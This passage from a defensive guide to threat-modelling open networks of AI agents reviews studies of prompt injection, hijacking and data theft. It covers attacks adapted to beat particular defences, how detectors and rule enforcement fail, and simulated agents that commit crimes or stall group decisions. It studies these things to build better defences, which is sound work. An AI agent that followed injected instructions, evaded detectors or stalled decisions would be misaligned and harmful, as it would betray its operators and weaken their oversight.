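| AGrail, an agent that checks safety | 7% | 12% | 97% | 20% |
| G-Safeguard, which cuts off suspicious agents | 31% | 46% | 93% | 43% |
| ACI-Sentinel, which keeps only text relevant to the task | 44% | 0% | 7% | 10% |

Repeating the task almost eliminated hijacking and disruption, but data theft rose from 60 to 72 per cent. An and colleagues explain that in these thefts the attacker's goal is hidden inside the legitimate task, so repeating the task reinforces both. Anyone testing only for hijacking would have recommended a defence that makes data theft easier.

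AGrail's disruption figure can mislead, because AGrail itself caused much of the disruption. With it installed and no attacker present, MetaGPT solved 7 per cent of tasks. G-Safeguard transferred poorly to MetaGPT. Its designers had assumed that all agents have the same profile and settle the answer by majority vote, but MetaGPT's agents have different roles and build one answer together.

ACI-Sentinel did best overall, but An and colleagues designed it themselves. On AgentVerse, it reduced hijacking from 50 to 12 per cent, but disruption rose from 60 to 74 per cent. When the researchers refined the hijacking attacks against it, the attacks' success rate rose from 7 to 37 per cent on AutoGen and from 0 to 10 per cent on MetaGPT.

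ACIArena is useful evidence on messages and injected instructions in the example network. It has no registry, ratings or competing principals, and its single attacker cannot collude with anyone.

### Letting the attacker try again

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) had language models attack other models in 21 scenarios. The attacker saw each reply and could change its approach, while the defender started afresh every time. Attacks succeeded in 0 to 1 per cent of contests when only the first round counted, and in 7.9 to 16.8 per cent when the attacker had 15 rounds. Three attacking models together found about twice as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone, but they ran three times as many contests.

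A success rate therefore means little without the number of attempts it is based on. Even if the shop blocked each identity after one failed attack, the attacker in the example network could make 25 attempts.

*AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten defences with attacks that a model rewrote for each defence. On an agent running GPT-4o-mini, five of them kept the success rate of fixed attacks close to zero, but of those five only Progent did so against the rewritten attacks. Progent enforces its limits outside the model, where persuasive wording has less effect. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that adapting the attacks did not help against a defence outside the model. They succeeded 4.2 per cent of the time before adaptation and 2.6 per cent after. These results are preliminary and come from three runs, so the small fall is probably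 chance.

Defences can also fail because the network changes, even if the attacker does not. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, trained detectors on records of which tools an agent had called. When they hid the names of all the tools, one detector's false-alarm rate rose from 4.5 to 74 per cent. No detector trained on one benchmark did better than chance at telling attacked runs from normal ones on a second benchmark, though one type was almost perfect when trained and tested on the second. In the example network, where agents keep meeting new agents and tools, a detector's original test results may soon no longer show how well it works.

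### Enforcing rules between agents

Progent protects the agent whose operator installs it. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) tested rules that several organisations enforce on one another. Ten agents, all running on a Grok model, lived in a simulated town where they could work, vote, steal, punch, intimidate and burn down buildings. Each action became a signed entry in a shared record, and software checked whether a rule allowed the entry before the action took effect.

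The strict rule worked every time across four studies and 79 runs. It blocked all 341 attempted crimes in 18 runs. Signing actions without enforcing a rule made no meaningful difference.

Punishing agents after a crime worked less well. When agents could report crimes from anywhere, the signed record proved 92 per cent of reports, compared with 42 per cent for witnesses. But the median time from a punishment to the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. One agent, whose profile instructed it to create conflict, committed 86 per cent of the crimes in that study. A deposit might deter a translation firm that wants to make money but have no effect on an agent instructed to cause disruption.

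The last study divided the agents among three organisations and let one organisation cheat. When the cheating organisation also hosted the platform, it allowed 71 crimes by its own agents, upheld none of the 42 complaints about them, and upheld all 55 of its false accusations against others. With a shared record, an agent's action took effect only if every organisation other than its own accepted it. The same cheating then produced no crimes and no false convictions.

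These results support checks by each party, but only under narrow conditions. The agents could not attack the protocol, and the researchers did not measure how much usefulness honest agents lost. Two of the three researchers designed the protocol and all three designed its rule system, although they registered their plans in advance and published the data.

The acceptance rule also gives every organisation a veto. The cheating organisation did not use its veto against honest agents, so the study did not test that attack. With three known members, the others could expel an organisation that blocked everything. On a public registry, the attacker could join as 25 organisations and use each one's veto to block honest work. The method suits a federation with known members and rules that software can check, such as a payment limit, but it cannot determine whether a translation is accurate.

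### Why most alarms would be false

Some attacks break no exact rule, so a network also needs detectors. Suppose, for illustration, that one task in 1,000 contains an attack, and a detector catches 96 per cent of attacks but wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless tasks.

In 100,000 tasks there are 100 attacks, of which the detector catches 96. It also flags 2 per cent of the 99,900 harmless tasks, or 1,998. Only 96 of the 2,094 alarms are real, which is 4.6 per cent. In general,

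share of alarms that are real = *πd* / (*πd* + (1 − *π*)*f*),

where *π* is the share of tasks with an attack, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. The same detector looks very different as *π* changes.

| Share of tasks with an attack | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.6% |
| 1 in 100 | 33% |
| 1 in 10 | 84% |
| 1 in 2 | 98% |

Most published tests resemble the bottom rows of the table. In eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up 16 to 86 per cent of the test sets that also included normal cases. When 2 per cent of cases were attacks, one of their own detectors raised about 12 false alarms for every true one.

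If the example network handled 1,000 tasks a day, it would get about 21 alarms, 20 of them false. If each alarm took ten minutes to check, someone would spend three and a half hours a day to find one attack, and might start dismissing alarms without reading them.

Even detecting every attack would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 4.8 per cent. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2 per cent to just under 0.1 per cent.

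That is hard to achieve for text about security. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) found that a detector with excellent results on standard test data wrongly flagged about a third of harmless, security-related prompts from public collections. They chose these prompts to provoke errors, so the rate on everyday messages should be lower. But a filter with this fault could block warnings between agents like those that slowed the spread of cheating in Vaid's experiments.

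Retraining a detector to catch more attacks can also make it raise more false alarms. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), researchers retrained a detector on their own attack pages. On one type of agent, successful attacks fell from 91.5 per cent to zero, but false alarms rose from 1.1 to 38.9 per cent.

Checking fewer tasks is often better. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends concentrating checks on high-value decisions, where attacks are likely to be more common. Suppose payments to new suppliers make up 5 per cent of the shop's tasks but attract half of the attacks. One in 100 of those payments then contains an attack, and about a third of the alarms are real. The shop needs other protection for the tasks it doesn't check, such as the limits on what its agent can do.

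A second check on flagged tasks also helps if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. With the same illustrative rates, it would then leave 92 real alarms and 40 false ones per 100,000 tasks. The tester has to measure both checks together to find out whether their mistakes are independent.

Small tests cannot confirm a low false-alarm rate. If a detector raises no alarm in 60 independent harmless runs, its true false-alarm rate could still be about 5 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 0.1 per cent, a tester needs about 3,000 such runs without an alarm.

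### Matching each threat to a defence

The table applies the evidence to the example network. "Moderate" evidence means that a defence of this type withstood adaptive attacks in at least one test. "Limited" means that the tests were small or simulated, that they included no adaptive attackers, or that adaptive attackers had some success. "Thin" means that the evidence is mainly reasoning. No defence here has strong evidence, which would require success against adaptive attackers in several different networks.

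| Threat | Defence | Main assumption | Evidence | Who can apply it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake ratings | Deposits that cheats lose, and one vote per principal | Someone can prove fraud and link identities to owners | Limited | Registry or platform |
| Fake ratings | Scores that start from suppliers the shop knows | Those suppliers are honest and know suitable agents | Limited | The shop |
| Crowded or misleading listings | A second registry, and past suppliers on every shortlist | The attacker has not filled both registries | Thin | The shop |
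| Altered tasks | Signed traces | Agents in the chain do not collude | Limited | Every agent in the chain |
| Injected instructions | Limits on payments and web addresses, outside the model | The owner can list what to allow | Moderate | The shop |
| Injections that spread | Separating instructions from data in messages | Every operator runs the same software | Limited | All operators together |
| Poisoned memory | Only the owner changes standing preferences, and each note names its source | The source records are true | Limited | The shop, for its own memory |
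| Poisoned joint model | A median with one proposal per principal | The coordinator can link identities | Thin | The coordinator |
| Persuasion and false witnesses | Adjustable trust with continuing checks, and referees the shop chooses | The shop knows some of the right answers | Limited | The shop, for its own agent |
| Captured ranking service | A second service, and regular choices without either | The services have separate owners | Thin | The shop or a group of customers |
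| Broken rules between members | A shared record that each member checks | Members are known, and software can decide the rule | Limited | A federation |

The shop can apply six of these eleven defences alone. The other five depend on other parties adopting them, and the shop's threat model should not count them as protection until that happens. Identity checks are among these five. Reid and colleagues note that the technical standards for agent credentials are mature, but no widely trusted organisation issues the credentials.

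### Defences that work against one another

Free entry lets a new translator start work today, but it also lets the attacker register another 25 identities. The network could allow free entry for jobs under $20 and require a deposit for anything larger. If each identity could take one small job before the network expelled it, the attacker could use 25 identities to steal up to $500, then register again. The network would be accepting a recurring loss to admit newcomers. Expulsion is also imperfect because, as Reid and colleagues point out, there is no reliable way to tell everyone that a credential is no longer valid without a central provider. Credentials that expire quickly would help, but they don't suit long-running agents well.

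Tracing an attack requires records, which can reveal secrets. In the system that Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested, every party holds a copy of every entry, and the computers that relay entries can see who exchanges them with whom. Small disclosures can also add up. Chugh and colleagues had five students' agents each ask a professor's agent about one weekday. The professor's agent disclosed availability and named calendar events in every run.

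The shop could put only a hash of the contract in the shared record and give the full text to an auditor if a dispute arises. The auditor could then detect any change, but another agent monitoring the record could not spot a planted instruction during the job.

Agents that resist persuasion have more trouble agreeing. In the earlier model of group opinion, agents that stick to their first view resist 25 honest lawyers who have read a new Polish law as strongly as they resist the attacker's 25 identities.

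If a group needs everyone's consent to make a decision, one agent can stall it with excuses. Accepting four votes out of five would stop a single agent from blocking decisions, but on an open network an attacker could supply all four votes. The group has to settle who counts as a separate voter before it relaxes the unanimity rule.

### When the threat model is good enough

No threat model lists every attack. As Reid and colleagues explain, a test can show that an agent has a dangerous ability but cannot prove that it lacks one it has reason to hide. A threat model can still be adequate for a particular decision, such as whether to let the shop's agent spend $500 a day with new suppliers. It should meet four conditions.

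- Every trust boundary has an owner, a named person who must act if something goes wrong there.
- Every assumption has a test and a result that would count as failure.
- A named person has accepted the remaining risk in writing.
- A list of events tells the owners when to revise the model.

Nobody at the shop controls the public registry, but someone can still be responsible for how the shop's agent uses the registry's ratings, with the authority to stop using them. If nobody has the power to change or close a connection, the threat model is not ready.

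The written acceptance should include an amount, a reason and an expiry date. The owner might accept losing up to $500 in a day, because software outside the model enforces that limit and the shop could survive the loss. The loss from a leaked contract has no such limit, so the owner should handle that risk separately, perhaps by keeping the most sensitive contracts off the network.

The next table gives tests and revision events for some of the shop's assumptions. The numbers are starting points that the owner can adjust.

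| Assumption | Test | Event that triggers revision |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker has 25 identities | Repeat the tests with 50 and 100 | Anyone traces more than 25 identities to one owner |
| The registry leaves ratings unchanged | Compare a saved sample with the live ratings each month | A rating changes after its author posted it |
| The spending limit holds even if an attacker fools the model | Order the agent to pay an unapproved account | The payment software or a permission changes |
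| The detector wrongly flags 2% of harmless tasks | Review a random sample of tasks each month | The rate passes 4% |
| The agent's model resists known injections | Rerun the attacks, with repeated attempts | The shop changes model, or a new attack succeeds |
| The ranking services are independent | Compare their owners and their mistakes | The services merge or begin to share mistakes |

The threat model also needs review after an incident, a near miss, a new protocol version or a large rise in the value of jobs. It should be reviewed at regular intervals too, because an open network can change without any single event. Reid and colleagues describe a booking agent that passes its tests alongside a few others and, six months later, competes with dozens. They recommend updating the tests regularly and comparing the agent with a fixed internal baseline. If the shop's agent still does well on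 an unchanged set of 50 tasks but worse on live ones, the network has probably changed. If it does worse on both, the shop should check its own agent first.

Some signs of a poor threat model are visible before any testing. It may assign a defence to "the community" or depend on every participant behaving well. It may give a single attack success rate without stating the number of attempts, the AI models tested or what the attacker knew. A detector's accuracy may come from a test in which half the cases were attacks, with no estimate for live traffic. The threat model may also treat a valid signature as proof of honesty, or count identities as if each had a different owner. Another sign is an assumption copied from a research paper, such as fewer than a third of agents being hostile, and applied to a network where anyone can register more agents. If a table matches every threat to a defence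 and lists no remaining risk, the owner should ask which attacks succeeded in testing.
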